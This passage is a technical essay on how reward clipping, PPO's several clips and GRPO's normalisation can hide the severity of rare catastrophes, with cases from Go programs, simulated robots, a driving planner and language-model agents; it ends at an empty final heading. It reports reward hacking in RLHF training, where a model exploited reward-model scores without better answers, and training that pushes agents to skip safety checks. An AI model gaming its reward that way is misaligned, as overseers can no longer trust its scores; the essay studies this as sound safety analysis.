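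Showing an agent the full loss can make training unstable. In experiments by Schaul and colleagues, Pop-Art's running averages reacted so strongly to these events that the agent's performance repeatedly collapsed. Their own method stayed stable by dividing prediction errors by a measure of spread that covers everything the agent has experienced since training began. However, they don't report that any agent learned to stop in time. Training can stay stable after an enormous loss without the agent learning to avoid it, and one glitch in one game is little evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere.

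### Win or loss in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and whoever has more points at the end wins. DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo only on whether it won or lost, so the margin did not affect the reward. AlphaGo would choose a 99% chance of winning by one and a half points over an 80% chance of winning by 20.

Go programs trained only on wins and losses tend to give up points once they are ahead. In March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo played a move that commentators took for a blunder, and then won. In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) attribute such moves to the reward, which gives every winning final position the same score. The reward is saturated at the top, so giving up points doesn't lower it as long as the program still wins.

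Win-loss rewards cause more trouble when a program is losing. In a handicap game of Go, the weaker player gets extra stones on the board, so the stronger player starts well behind. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) notes that programs trained on wins and losses play such games badly. When every move looks likely to lose, the program's estimated chances of winning are nearly the same for all of them, and tiny errors in the estimates can decide which one it plays. A human player in the same position would try to reduce the deficit and wait for a mistake, but a program trained this way gets the same reward for a narrow loss as for a heavy one.

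The best-known case is the fourth game against Lee, the only one of five that AlphaGo lost. Lee's move 78 was a wedge into the centre of the board, and AlphaGo answered it with a mistake. American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016) reports that commentators called Lee's move brilliant. According to WFDD's *After three losses master go player scores win against computer*, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that the program still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% after the mistake, and that the estimate "dived on move 87". From move 87 until about move 101, AlphaGo played moves that commentators considered very bad, and it resigned after move 180.

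The win-loss reward could explain only part of what happened in this game. A losing program has the same incentive to gamble as an agent at the floor of a clipped reward, but AlphaGo made its decisive mistake at move 79, when it estimated that it was ahead and had no reason to gamble. It resigned only when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20%, so the estimate was apparently higher than that for much of the remaining game. At those odds, good and bad moves should still differ clearly in expected reward.

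AlphaGo chose its moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which probably accounts for some of the bad play. This method examines promising continuations in depth and largely ignores the rest, so it can miss a strong reply that looked unlikely at first. David Ormerod, a Go commentator, thought this weakness caused the program's failure to deal with move 78, and he described the moves that followed as typical mistakes of programs that use this method. Nobody can rerun the game with a different reward to see which moves would change, so the game is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

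Go also differs from the four-outcome example in a more basic way. Under the rules of Go, a loss by 50 points is no worse than a loss by half a point, so a program that risks the larger loss for a slightly better chance of winning is playing correctly, even if its moves look odd. Go shows what behaviour a flat reward produces, but the flat reward is right for Go, whereas clipping in the four-outcome example removes a difference that matters.

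### Rewarding the score instead

A win-loss reward can make a program careless about points. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* warned in 2018 that rewarding points to fix this would weaken the program, because a small chance of an enormous win could outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average of 0.4 points. Another move wins by 40 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 5, for an average of 4. A program that maximises its average score would choose the second move and lose four games out of five.

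Pasqualini and colleagues trained Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero, on a small 9×9 Go board with the final score difference as its reward. Over 1.4 million games against itself, it became a competent player, then stopped improving. It ended up about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a related program that had learned from wins and losses over a similar number of games. Elo is a standard measure of playing strength, and at that distance the score-trained program would beat SAI about once in 5,600 games.

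It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, despite holding a clear advantage in several. It would not sacrifice a few stones for a better result later. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to widen its lead when a narrow win was available, and lost as a result.

This result comes from one training run on a small board. Learning may also have suffered because a single point can decide who wins, which the researchers mention as a common argument against using scores. Still, the overreaching is what one would expect from the averages. An agent trained on an unclipped reward pursues whatever that reward measures, which here was something other than winning.

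### KataGo's compromise

KataGo, an open Go program that David Wu released in 2019, combines both kinds of reward. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, wanted it to be useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap, where a program has to distinguish between good and bad moves even when the result is no longer in doubt. KataGo therefore gets +1 for a win or -1 for a loss, plus a smaller term that depends on the final score difference x:

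u_score(x) = c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, and c sets how much the score matters. Wu set c to 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens out in both directions, so the score term stays between −c and c. With c at 0.5, the worst win is worth more than the best loss.

The term therefore saturates too. On a full 19×19 board, with x₀ at 0 and c at 0.5, a loss by 10 points has a total value of about -1.15. Losing by 100 points instead lowers the value by about 0.29, to -1.44, but losing by 300 lowers it by only about another 0.04, to -1.48.

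KataGo reduces this problem by re-centring the curve at the start of each search. It sets x₀ to its current estimate of the final score, so the curve is steepest near the likely result. If the estimate is a 100-point loss, losing by 90 instead raises the score term by about 0.15. If the curve were centred on zero, the same improvement would raise it by only 0.006. The reward therefore still favours smaller losses when the program is far behind, although it remains bounded.

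Wu chose a curve that flattens so that KataGo would improve its score in simple and likely ways, rather than pursue large but improbable gains or avoid large but improbable losses. If KataGo predicts an even score, a move with a 1% chance of losing by 300 points lowers the expected score term by about 0.005. If the curve continued in a straight line from its centre, the reduction would be about ten times as large.

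Wu did not train a version of KataGo without the score term, so his results don't show how much the term changed its play. Separately from its reward, KataGo's network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. Wu tested a version without these predictions, and it needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. According to Wu, the final territory helps identify which part of the board the network misjudged, which a loss alone does not. Information about how badly a game went can therefore help a program learn even when its reward ignores the margin.

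Giving little weight to improbable large losses makes sense in Go, where the worst outcome is losing the game. The same curve would be a poor choice for an agent whose designer most wants to prevent rare large losses.

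## Which of PPO's clips hide how bad an outcome was?

Clipping in PPO usually means limiting how far one batch of experience can change the policy, but PPO implementations also clip several other quantities. Clipping rewards or advantages changes the record of how bad an outcome was. The other clips leave that record unchanged and limit how strongly training responds to it. They usually do less damage, but they can still matter when catastrophes are rare.

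Most of these clips get little or no mention in the 2017 paper that introduced PPO. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues found them among nine additions to the core algorithm in OpenAI's standard code (*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, 2020).

### Clipping the reward

For Atari games, OpenAI's code replaces each reward with its sign (+1, 0 or -1). With whole-number rewards, this is the same as clipping to the range from -1 to 1. With fractional rewards, it also removes differences in size between rewards within that range. If the four example rewards are divided by 1000, an ordinary clip leaves them unchanged, but taking the sign turns both -0.001 and -1 into -1, so the minor failure and the catastrophe become equal again. A precaution with a reward of -0.05 in a step of its own would also get -1, the same as a catastrophe.

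This clip cannot limit how much expected reward an agent loses when it loses a life in an Atari game. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that the Atari code treats a lost life as the end of the game during training, so the agent loses all the reward it expected from its remaining lives.

For simulated robots, the code first divides rewards by a measure of their spread. It keeps a rolling discounted sum of rewards,

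Rₜ = γRₜ₋₁ + rₜ,

and divides each reward by the standard deviation of this sum over training so far. It does not subtract an average, so rewards keep their signs. Then it clips the result, usually to [-5, 5] or [-10, 10]. The table shows what the wider range does to the four outcomes at three different spreads.

| Outcome | Original | Spread of 1 | Spread of 30 | Spread of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
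| Success | +1 | +1 | +0.033 | +0.01 |
| Minor failure | -1 | -1 | -0.033 | -0.01 |
| Serious harm | -10 | -10 | -0.33 | -0.1 |
| Catastrophe | -1000 | -10 | -10 | -10 |

With a spread of 1, the serious harm and the catastrophe get the same score. With a spread of 30, their scores are far apart, but the success and the minor failure get nearly the same score. With a spread of 100, the catastrophe just fits inside the range, and the scores keep all their original ratios.

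On the designer's scale, the floor is at minus ten times the spread, and the spread shrinks as catastrophes become rarer. The less often an agent has caused a catastrophe, the more this code's clipping hides how bad one is. In a single-step task where every outcome is either a success or a catastrophe, clipping affects the catastrophe's score once fewer than about one attempt in 100 ends in one. At one in 1,000, the spread is about 32, so the floor is about −320. At one in a million, the spread is about 1 and the floor about −10, so a catastrophe scores no worse than a serious harm would. In long tasks, clipping begins only when catastrophes are rarer, because the rolling sum varies more than a single reward does. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards that are independent from step to step, the threshold is about one catastrophe in 5,000 steps.

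According to a post on the ICLR Blog Track, there is no clear evidence that clipping rewards after scaling them helps learning. Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four additions (reward scaling, a clip on the critic's loss, a method of initializing the networks and a step size that shrinks over time) on two simulated walking robots. The best results required all of them except the critic's clip. The researchers lacked the computing power to include reward clipping.

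They did use a search to choose the reward range, along with other settings, for a version of PPO without its limit on policy changes. The search selected ±30 for one robot, ±10 for another and ±2.5 for a third. Because it varied many settings at once, little can be learned from these results about the effect of the range itself, but they don't suggest that one range suits every task. None of these tasks has an outcome like the -1000 one, so they could not show the harm done by hiding how bad such an outcome is.

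The robot code also clips the agent's observations, typically at ten standard deviations from the average. A pressure reading 12 standard deviations above average then looks the same to the agent as one 40 above. If the first comes before a minor failure and the second before an explosion, the agent cannot learn to use that reading to tell the two situations apart, even if it receives the full penalty for the explosion.

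### Clipping reward-model scores and advantages

Language-model training took over many of these habits. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested them on a model with seven billion parameters and combined the ones that worked into a recipe called PPO-max. It transforms each reward-model score r like this:

clip((r − mean) / spread, −δ, δ)

The mean and spread come from past scores, and δ sets the range. Zheng and colleagues tried 0.3, among other values. If past scores have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, a δ of 0.3 turns the four outcomes' scores into +0.3, -0.3, -0.3 and -0.3.

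This clip was meant to stop reward hacking. In ordinary PPO training, the model fell into fixed patterns that earned unusually high scores while its answers got no better. That is a reason to cap high scores, and the clip limits low scores too only because its range is symmetric.

Scaling the scores without clipping them made little difference to training, unlike in the robot experiments. Normalising and clipping them made training more stable, although a run with δ at 0.3 still showed signs that it would collapse if it ran longer. Wider ranges let the policy change more and reach higher scores, but higher scores didn't mean better answers. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend a loose clip combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. PPO-max adds this penalty after clipping, so the clip doesn't limit it. With a tight range, the penalty can exceed the most that the reward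 model can add or subtract.

They also tried clipping advantages, which had a similar effect on stability. The effect on severity is harder to predict, because an advantage depends on the policy's current average reward. In the four-outcome example, a policy that chooses all four actions equally often has a large negative advantage for the catastrophe and large positive ones for the rest. Clipping these to [-1, 1] gives +1, +1, +1 and -1, so the serious harm gets the same advantage as the success. Once the policy almost never causes the catastrophe, the serious harm's advantage turns negative, and clipping gives it the same advantage as the catastrophe. Unlike a reward clip, an advantage clip can leave the critic's training data intact, so the critic may learn how bad a catastrophe is even though the policy does not.

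Current software differs in whether it clips rewards at all:

- OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide* gives a default that clips raw rewards to the range from -10 to 10 before calculating advantages.
- Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* has no setting for clipping rewards, and leaves reward normalisation off by default.
- verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a list of training settings last updated in July 2026, has several clips but none for rewards.

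OpenRLHF's default range is probably harmless for many reward models. Hugging Face's two scored example answers got 3.9 and 6.8, well inside the range. The default is riskier when a developer writes the reward function by hand. If the function returned the four example rewards, training would treat a serious harm and a catastrophe as equal, and nothing in the reward function would show this. Widening the range or dividing all rewards by 100 would fix the problem.

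### The ratio clip

The clip that PPO is known for comes next. PPO collects a batch of experience with its current policy and then usually makes several updates from that batch. For each action in the batch, it compares the action's new probability with its old one:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

It then adjusts the policy to maximise the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where A is the advantage and ε is usually 0.2. The clip acts on the ratio ρ. The advantage multiplies both terms at its full size, so the objective still contains the severity of the outcome.

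At the first update, ρ is 1 for every action and the clip has no effect. If an action has a negative advantage, the updates make it less likely and ρ falls. Once ρ is below 1 − ε, the second term is smaller than the first. The second term is a constant, so the action's gradient is zero. With ε = 0.2, training stops pushing down an action that started at a probability of 5% once it reaches 4%, whether its advantage is -1 or -100. If updates for other actions make the bad action more likely, the first term is smaller and training keeps pushing the action down.

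The next batch comes from the updated policy, so ρ starts again at 1. If every batch lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 20%, it falls from 5% to below 0.01% in 28 batches. The ratio clip thus limits the speed of learning but doesn't set a minimum reward. However, two failures that both reach the limit in every batch become less likely at the same rate, even if one is much worse than the other.

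The ratio clip limits how far the policy moves on each batch, but severity still affects the direction. Clipped rewards favoured a policy that accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe to avoid minor failures. With full rewards, a batch with a typical share of catastrophes moves PPO away from that policy.

In language models, PPO applies the limit to each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so the probability of a whole answer can change by much more. If every token in a ten-token answer becomes 20% less likely, the whole answer becomes 89% less likely. The clip may also rarely take effect. By default, verl goes through each batch only once, so only earlier updates from other samples can move a sample's ratio away from 1.

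Engineers now often set different limits for increases and decreases in an action's probability. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how each limit affects the randomness of a language model's choices. The lower limit, which applies to actions with negative advantages, keeps the model more random, while the upper limit makes it less random. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, the researchers used the two limits to keep models exploring different solutions. A developer who tightens the lower limit to encourage exploration also slows the removal of bad actions, including the worst ones.

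### Rare catastrophes

A limit on each batch can hide severity when most batches contain no catastrophe. For example, the safety check lowers the reward by 0.05 and prevents a 1% risk of catastrophe. If each batch contains 20 attempts without the check, about 82% of batches contain no catastrophe, and skipping the check looks slightly better than doing it in those batches, but disastrous in the other 18%.

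Suppose that every batch changes the probability of skipping by the full 20% in whichever direction the batch favours. While skipping is still uncommon, its probability typically grows by about 11% per batch, even though skipping is much worse on average and the code has not clipped any rewards. With 60 or more such attempts in each batch, enough batches contain a catastrophe that the probability falls instead.

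This calculation deliberately uses an extreme case, and ordinary batches may move the policy by much less than the limit. However, PPO code makes large moves more likely by normalising advantages within each small group of samples, which can enlarge a difference as small as 0.05.

Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt observed a similar effect with a rare success in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020). They gave PPO a choice of 100 actions. Half gave no reward, almost all the others gave about 0.5, and one gave 1 on average. PPO got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. When a batch doesn't include the best action, the update tends to raise the probabilities of the mediocre ones as far as the clip allows, which makes the best action even less likely to appear in the next batch.

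With a step size a hundred times smaller, PPO still failed in 15% of runs. When the researchers replaced the ratio clip with a penalty on the distance between the new policy and the old one, all 20 runs succeeded. The experiment supports the mechanism, but it had no large losses, so it doesn't show how often PPO would fail to learn from a rare catastrophe.

### The limit leaks

The ratio clip removes a sample's gradient only after ρ has passed the limit, so a single large update can push ρ far beyond it. Engstrom and colleagues measured the ratios while PPO trained a simulated humanoid, and the largest ones consistently exceeded the limit. A large penalty can therefore have more effect than the formula suggests, but the result may be a bad policy.

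In Hsu and colleagues' second toy problem, an agent chooses a number, and the reward has one narrow peak near -0.9. Outside the interval from -1.0 to -0.8, the reward is pure noise. The policy is a bell curve whose centre and width PPO adjusts. The curve quickly moves to the peak and narrows, but after about ten rounds of training it drifts away and the reward collapses.

The narrowing causes the instability. If the curve has centre μ and width σ, an action a pulls the centre with a strength of

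(a − μ) / σ²

times its advantage. For an action three widths from the centre, this is 3/σ, so the pull is ten times stronger at a width of 0.01 than at 0.1. One unlucky sample can then throw the policy off the peak.

The agent cannot easily get back to the peak, because near and wide misses earn the same average reward and the noise doesn't indicate which direction is better. By then the policy is also too narrow to find the peak again by chance. If the reward fell steadily with distance from the peak, the agent could learn which way to move even from bad actions. A flat floor removes this information, which the agent needs to recover, even though no outcome here is catastrophic.

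A penalty on the distance between policies and a different kind of curve, one confined to a fixed range, both handled this problem better than the clip did. Hsu and colleagues point out that standard robot benchmarks would not reveal the failure, because their rewards mostly change smoothly and their designers have already chosen sensible action ranges.

On those benchmarks, PPO does not depend much on the ratio clip. The table gives average scores from Engstrom and colleagues, who trained at least 80 agents for each score.

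| Version of PPO | Walker | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Without the ratio clip | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| With the ratio clip but without the additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |

The version without the ratio clip used the additions that worked best in a search. It beat the bare algorithm on all three robots and roughly matched standard PPO on the humanoid. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that changing the ratio limit had little effect on their language model, and that penalising drift stabilised training better.

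So the additions, which include scaling and clipping rewards, seem to matter at least as much as the clip PPO is known for. A developer who wants the training signal to reflect how bad an outcome was therefore can't assume that all of them can be dropped. Reward scaling clearly helped the robots, and it doesn't make different rewards equal unless a clip follows it.

### Dual-clip PPO and old data

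The standard formula leaves one case without a limit. If an action has a negative advantage and its probability has risen a lot since the data was collected, ρA can become a very large negative number. This happens mainly when many machines collect experience in parallel, because some of it comes from a policy that is several updates old. Ye and colleagues dealt with the problem while training a program to play the video game Honor of Kings. Their dual-clip version changes the objective for negative advantages to

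max(min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A), cA),

where c is usually 3. The software guide *Dual-Clip PPO* explains that the extra term prevents destructive updates from old data and is needed only for training of this kind. OpenRLHF offers it as an option, while verl's settings include the constant with a default of 3.

The extra limit cA scales with the advantage, so a catastrophe still lowers the objective more than a minor failure does. But once ρ exceeds 3, the sample's objective no longer changes with the policy, so its gradient is zero whatever the advantage. Suppose an action had a probability of 1% when it caused a catastrophe, and other updates have since raised it to 4%. Standard PPO would push that probability down with four times the usual force, while dual-clip PPO would get no gradient from this sample.

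The evidence of a catastrophe thus stops affecting the update just when the policy has become much more likely to repeat it. Newer data can correct this if it includes another catastrophe. A second catastrophe matters little in a simulated game, but waiting for one is a worse plan where the harm is real.

### The critic's clip

PPO's code often limits how far the critic's prediction V can move as well. It minimises the larger of two squared errors:

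max[(V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)²]

Once V has moved more than ε towards the target, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped one and no longer depends on V, so learning from that sample stops until the next batch. The limit ε is commonly 0.2 or 0.5, whatever the scale of the rewards.

Suppose the critic predicts 0 for two situations, one that always ends in serious harm (-10) and one that always ends in catastrophe (-1000). If each batch moves both predictions by the limit of 0.5, they stay equal for 20 batches, until both reach -10. The prediction for catastrophe takes 2,000 batches to reach -1000. As with the policy, a large step can overshoot the limit and shorten the delay.

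Whether the delay affects the policy depends on how PPO calculates advantages. It usually combines observed rewards with the critic's predictions, and a setting λ between 0 and 1 determines the mix. If the critic predicts 0 everywhere, a penalty k steps after an action contributes

(γλ)ᵏ × penalty

to that action's advantage. With γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.95, a catastrophe 50 steps later contributes only about -47. With λ at 1, it contributes about -605. The critic is supposed to make up the difference by recognising dangerous situations in advance, which it can't do while its predictions lag. OpenRLHF and verl set both γ and λ to 1 by default, so in those systems a late catastrophe counts in full.

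Removing this clip carries little risk. Engstrom and colleagues found no evidence that the clip improves performance, and in a larger 2021 study by Andrychowicz and colleagues, cited by ICLR Blog Track, it seemed to hurt performance.

### Clipping the gradient

The last clip limits the length of the combined gradient of all the network's parameters. If the gradient is longer than the limit, the code scales all of it down to that limit, which is 0.5 in OpenAI's PPO code and 1 in verl and Hugging Face. This doesn't change the gradient's direction or each sample's share of it.

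One huge penalty can therefore shrink the other samples' contributions to the update. Suppose a group has 64 samples whose gradients each have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Their average has length 0.125, so the code doesn't clip it, and each sample contributes about 0.016. If one sample is a catastrophe with a gradient of length 1,000, the average has length of about 15.6, and the code shrinks it to 0.5. The catastrophe then accounts for nearly all of the update, and each other sample contributes about 0.0005, roughly a thirtieth of what it did before.

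Within this group, the catastrophe still counts a thousand times as much as an ordinary sample, but clipping shrinks the differences between groups. A serious harm with a gradient of length 10 would contribute about 0.16 to its own group's update without triggering the clip. A catastrophe is a hundred times worse but contributes at most 0.5, about three times as much. Once the gradient's length exceeds about 32, a larger penalty doesn't increase the size of the update. If catastrophes and serious harms rarely occur in the same group, training will respond to them much more similarly than the designer intended.

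Andrychowicz and colleagues found that this clip slightly improved results on robot tasks. Zheng and colleagues saw little difference between runs with different limits, but kept the clip in PPO-max. It is also a reasonable safeguard against the problem that first led engineers to clip rewards, since it stops a single extreme sample from wrecking the network without changing the rewards.

### How the clips compare

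The table lists the clips roughly in the order in which data reaches them.

| Clip | What it limits | Common setting | Does severity survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the reward | Reward for each step | +1, 0 or -1 | No |
| Reward clip after scaling | Reward relative to its spread | ±5 or ±10 | Only for losses within 5 or 10 times the spread |
| Clip on raw rewards or scores | Reward for an answer | ±10 in OpenRLHF | Only within the range |
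| Advantage clip | Result relative to the policy's average | Varies | Only within the range, which shifts as the policy changes |
| Ratio clip | Change in an action's probability per batch | 20% | Yes, but the response has a limit, which can hide rare catastrophes |
| Dual clip | Push from old data against bad actions | 3 times the advantage | Yes, until the action has become over three times as likely |
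| Critic's clip | Change in predicted value per batch | 0.2 or 0.5 | Yes, but the critic may learn it late |
| Gradient clip | Length of the whole update | 0.5 or 1 | Yes within a group of samples, only partly between groups |

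## Does dividing rewards by their spread restore the difference?

Normalisation can give a catastrophe the same advantage that a minor failure would have received in its place, even without any clipping. A catastrophe widens the spread of the rewards, and dividing by that spread cancels most of the catastrophe's size. This can happen even though normalisation has no fixed floor and never makes two different rewards in the same batch equal.

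### Why the size of a failure cancels

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover the rewards in that group. Every token in the answer gets this same number.

Suppose n − 1 answers earn the same reward and one earns L less. The group's mean is then L/n below the common reward, which puts the failure L(n − 1)/n below the mean. The standard deviation is L/√n. Dividing one by the other gives the failure an advantage of

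−(n − 1)/√n,

and L has disappeared. In a group of eight, the failure gets about -2.47 and each of the other answers gets +0.35. Among seven successes, a minor failure falls short by 2 points and a catastrophe by 1,001, yet both get -2.47. (This uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the squared deviations by n − 1. Dividing by n instead gives −√(n − 1), or -2.65, and L still cancels.)

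Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, points out that no member of a group of n answers can have a normalised score further from zero than (n − 1)/√n. Normalisation therefore limits how negative the advantage can be, though not the reward itself, and this limit depends only on the size of the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, note that in a group of two, the smallest possible, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards.

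The advantage mostly measures how unusual a failure is within its group. With pass-fail rewards and eight answers, a failure gets an advantage of -2.47 if it is the only one, -0.94 if four answers fail and -0.35 if seven do.

PPO code commonly applies the same formula to advantages, using the mean and spread of a minibatch of samples from many different situations. Larger batches preserve more of the difference in severity, but not much more. Suppose most advantages are around 1 in size and a minibatch of 64 contains one catastrophe with an advantage of -1,000. The spread rises to about 125, so the catastrophe ends up at about -7.9. An ordinary bad result in another minibatch stays at about -1, so the thousandfold difference shrinks to roughly eightfold.

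Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated-robot tasks for *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* and found that normalising advantages within minibatches made little difference to performance. Those tasks have no rare, enormous losses, so the result gives little reassurance about tasks with such losses.

### Eight answers

The next table shows the advantages calculated in three ways for a group with four successes, two minor failures, one serious harm and one catastrophe.

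| Outcome | Reward | Normalised | Clipped to [-1, 1], then normalised | Mean subtracted, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (four answers) | +1 | +0.36 | +0.94 | +127 |
| Minor failure (two answers) | -1 | +0.35 | -0.94 | +125 |
| Serious harm | -10 | +0.33 | -0.94 | +116 |
| Catastrophe | -1000 | -2.47 | -0.94 | -874 |

Without clipping, normalisation distinguishes the catastrophe from the other failures. But it also gives the two minor failures and the serious harm positive advantages, so training reinforces them almost as strongly as the successes. If the rewards are clipped before normalisation, training discourages every failure, but it discourages the catastrophe no more than the others.

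If a third minor failure replaces the catastrophe, the serious harm becomes the outlier and its advantage drops from +0.33 to -2.39. That is nearly the advantage the catastrophe had, though the catastrophe was a hundred times worse. Normalised advantages therefore rank outcomes correctly within a group but indicate very little about severity when compared between groups.

Dividing by the spread can reverse what an agent learns about precautions. In the earlier example, a safety check lowers the reward by 0.05 and prevents a 1% risk of catastrophe. If a group contains four attempts with the check and four without, there is about a 96% chance that none ends in catastrophe. Normalisation then magnifies the 0.05 difference, so each attempt that skipped the check gets +0.94 and each attempt that made it gets -0.94. In the other 4% of groups, the attempt that ends in catastrophe gets -2.47 and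 every other attempt gets +0.35.

The advantages of the four attempts without the check add up to about +3.7 in the common case and -1.4 in the rare one, so on average training pushes the agent to skip the check. Clipped rewards led to the same bad choice, but here the rewards still include the full -1000. Under these assumptions, a group would need roughly 500 attempts before training favoured the check on average. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts the typical group size at 4 to 16.

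### Dropping the division

A variant called Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right") subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the spread. It was designed to address a different problem. With pass-fail rewards, the spread is largest when half the answers are right and shrinks as the answers come to agree, so dividing by it gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe the methods as three ways of handling the spread: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO discards the groups in which it is zero.

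Leaving out the division also restores the difference in severity between groups. A lone failure among eight answers now gets −7L/8, which is −1.75 for a minor failure and about −876 for a catastrophe. In the safety-check example, the four attempts without the check get a total of +0.1 in a group with no catastrophe and about −500 in a group with one, so on average training now favours the check by a wide margin.

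Some evidence from simulated driving suggests that this matters for harm. In *Plan-R1*, Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) trained a planner to imitate human drivers and then refined it with GRPO. Their reward combines comfort, speed, progress and distance from danger, and drops to zero if the car hits something or leaves the drivable area. After the imitation stage, nearly 80% of the groups contained no such violation. The rewards in those groups differed only in qualities such as comfort, and dividing by a small spread magnified the differences. Groups with a violation had a larger spread, so the division shrank their signal. Tang and colleagues prove that this ordering holds if fewer than 30% of the rewards in an unsafe group are zero and the others average more than 0.8, as they did for their planner.

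Their remedy is to subtract the mean and divide by the same constant for every group. Scores in the table are out of 100.

| Training | Avoiding collisions | Staying in the drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 94.83 | 94.64 | 91.64 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 93.87 | 96.93 | 94.11 |
| Imitation, then GRPO with a fixed constant | 97.32 | 97.32 | 91.94 |

Standard GRPO made the planner faster and slightly more likely to crash, even though a crash eliminated the reward. With the fixed constant, the planner crashed less often than before but lost most of the gain in progress. The share of groups with a violation also fell during training, from 6.7% to 4.7%.

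Each method has only one score per measure, so chance may explain part of the gap, and standard GRPO did improve one of the two safety measures. The experiment shows that normalisation can make training favour comfort and speed over safety. It doesn't test whether a planner learns to prefer a mild collision to a severe one, because the reward is zero for every violation, whether the car scrapes a barrier or hits a pedestrian.

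Dropping the division also brings back advantages in the hundreds and the unstable updates that come with them. Dividing by a fixed constant instead helps only if the constant suits both the catastrophe and the ordinary differences. Dropping the division also can't recover anything that clipping removed earlier.

Dividing by the spread also leaves the baseline unchanged. In the group of eight, the serious harm still gets +116 because the catastrophe lowers the average. Garg and colleagues found the same pattern in ordinary training. They trained models to judge which of two solutions to a coding or mathematics problem was correct, with rewards of 1, 0.5, -1 and -2. In one case, a wrong judgment earned -1 in a group that averaged -1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of the answers were failures with positive advantages.

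The proposed fix, CoRPO, never lets the baseline fall below the score that separates right from wrong. With that threshold at 0 and no division by the spread, the advantages in the group of eight would equal the original rewards of +1, -1, -10 and -1000, so training would discourage every failure in proportion to its severity.

The benefits they measured were small. A model trained on coding problems and tested on mathematics got at least one of 16 attempts right on 90.1% of problems, compared with 88.8% for GRPO. On coding itself, it did slightly worse (87.2% against 87.8%). A positive advantage for a failure also may not always be a mistake. If every available answer is bad, a designer should want training to make the least bad one more likely.

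### When every answer fails

Normalisation can help in groups where all the answers fail, provided the rewards still differ. In a group with seven minor failures and one catastrophe, the catastrophe gets an advantage of -2.47 and each minor failure gets +0.35, so training moves the policy towards the milder outcome. Clipping the rewards first gives all eight answers a score of -1, so every advantage is zero with or without the division.

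Several methods try to use such groups. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) adds as many as four correct answers to an all-failure group of eight. This restores the contrast between right and wrong answers, but not between one failure and another. With four correct answers added to the clipped group, each remaining failure gets an advantage of -0.94, whether or not it is a catastrophe. *Learning from Failures* (2026) makes the general point that, with pass-fail rewards, every failed answer in a group containing a success gets the same negative advantage, whatever went wrong in it.

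A tiny difference in reward can also replace the zero advantages in an all-failure group with large ones. Suppose all eight failures in a group are clipped to -1, and one of them, a catastrophe, then earns a bonus of 0.01 for neat formatting. Normalisation gives the catastrophe an advantage of +2.47, the highest possible in a group of eight, and would do the same if the bonus were ten times smaller.

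Wang studied this kind of magnification in language-model agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. A success earned 10 points and a failure earned none. At each step, the agent also predicted what it would observe next and received 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. These extra rewards mostly cancel over an episode and add up to at most 0.1, so they seem too small to matter next to the 10 points for success.

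Early in training, many groups contained only failures, so the prediction reward was the main difference between attempts. The software pooled the individual steps of four attempts, up to 200 samples, which allows advantages of up to about 14. Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in the failed groups. The agent drifted towards situations it could predict perfectly and stopped completing tasks. All eleven runs that kept both the prediction reward and division by the spread collapsed in this way, across three model sizes. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the prediction reward produced advantages of about the same size and the same collapse.

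Removing only the division raised the success rate from 1.0% in the collapsed run to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for standard GRPO without the prediction reward. Throwing out the all-failure groups helped less, raising it to 39.6%. Most of these versions were trained only once, but the gap between collapse and recovery is far larger than the noise. The experiment measured task success, and the agents could not do serious harm. It bears on severity because it shows that a trivial difference between failures can steer training once the important differences are gone.

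### Noise, and a case for dividing

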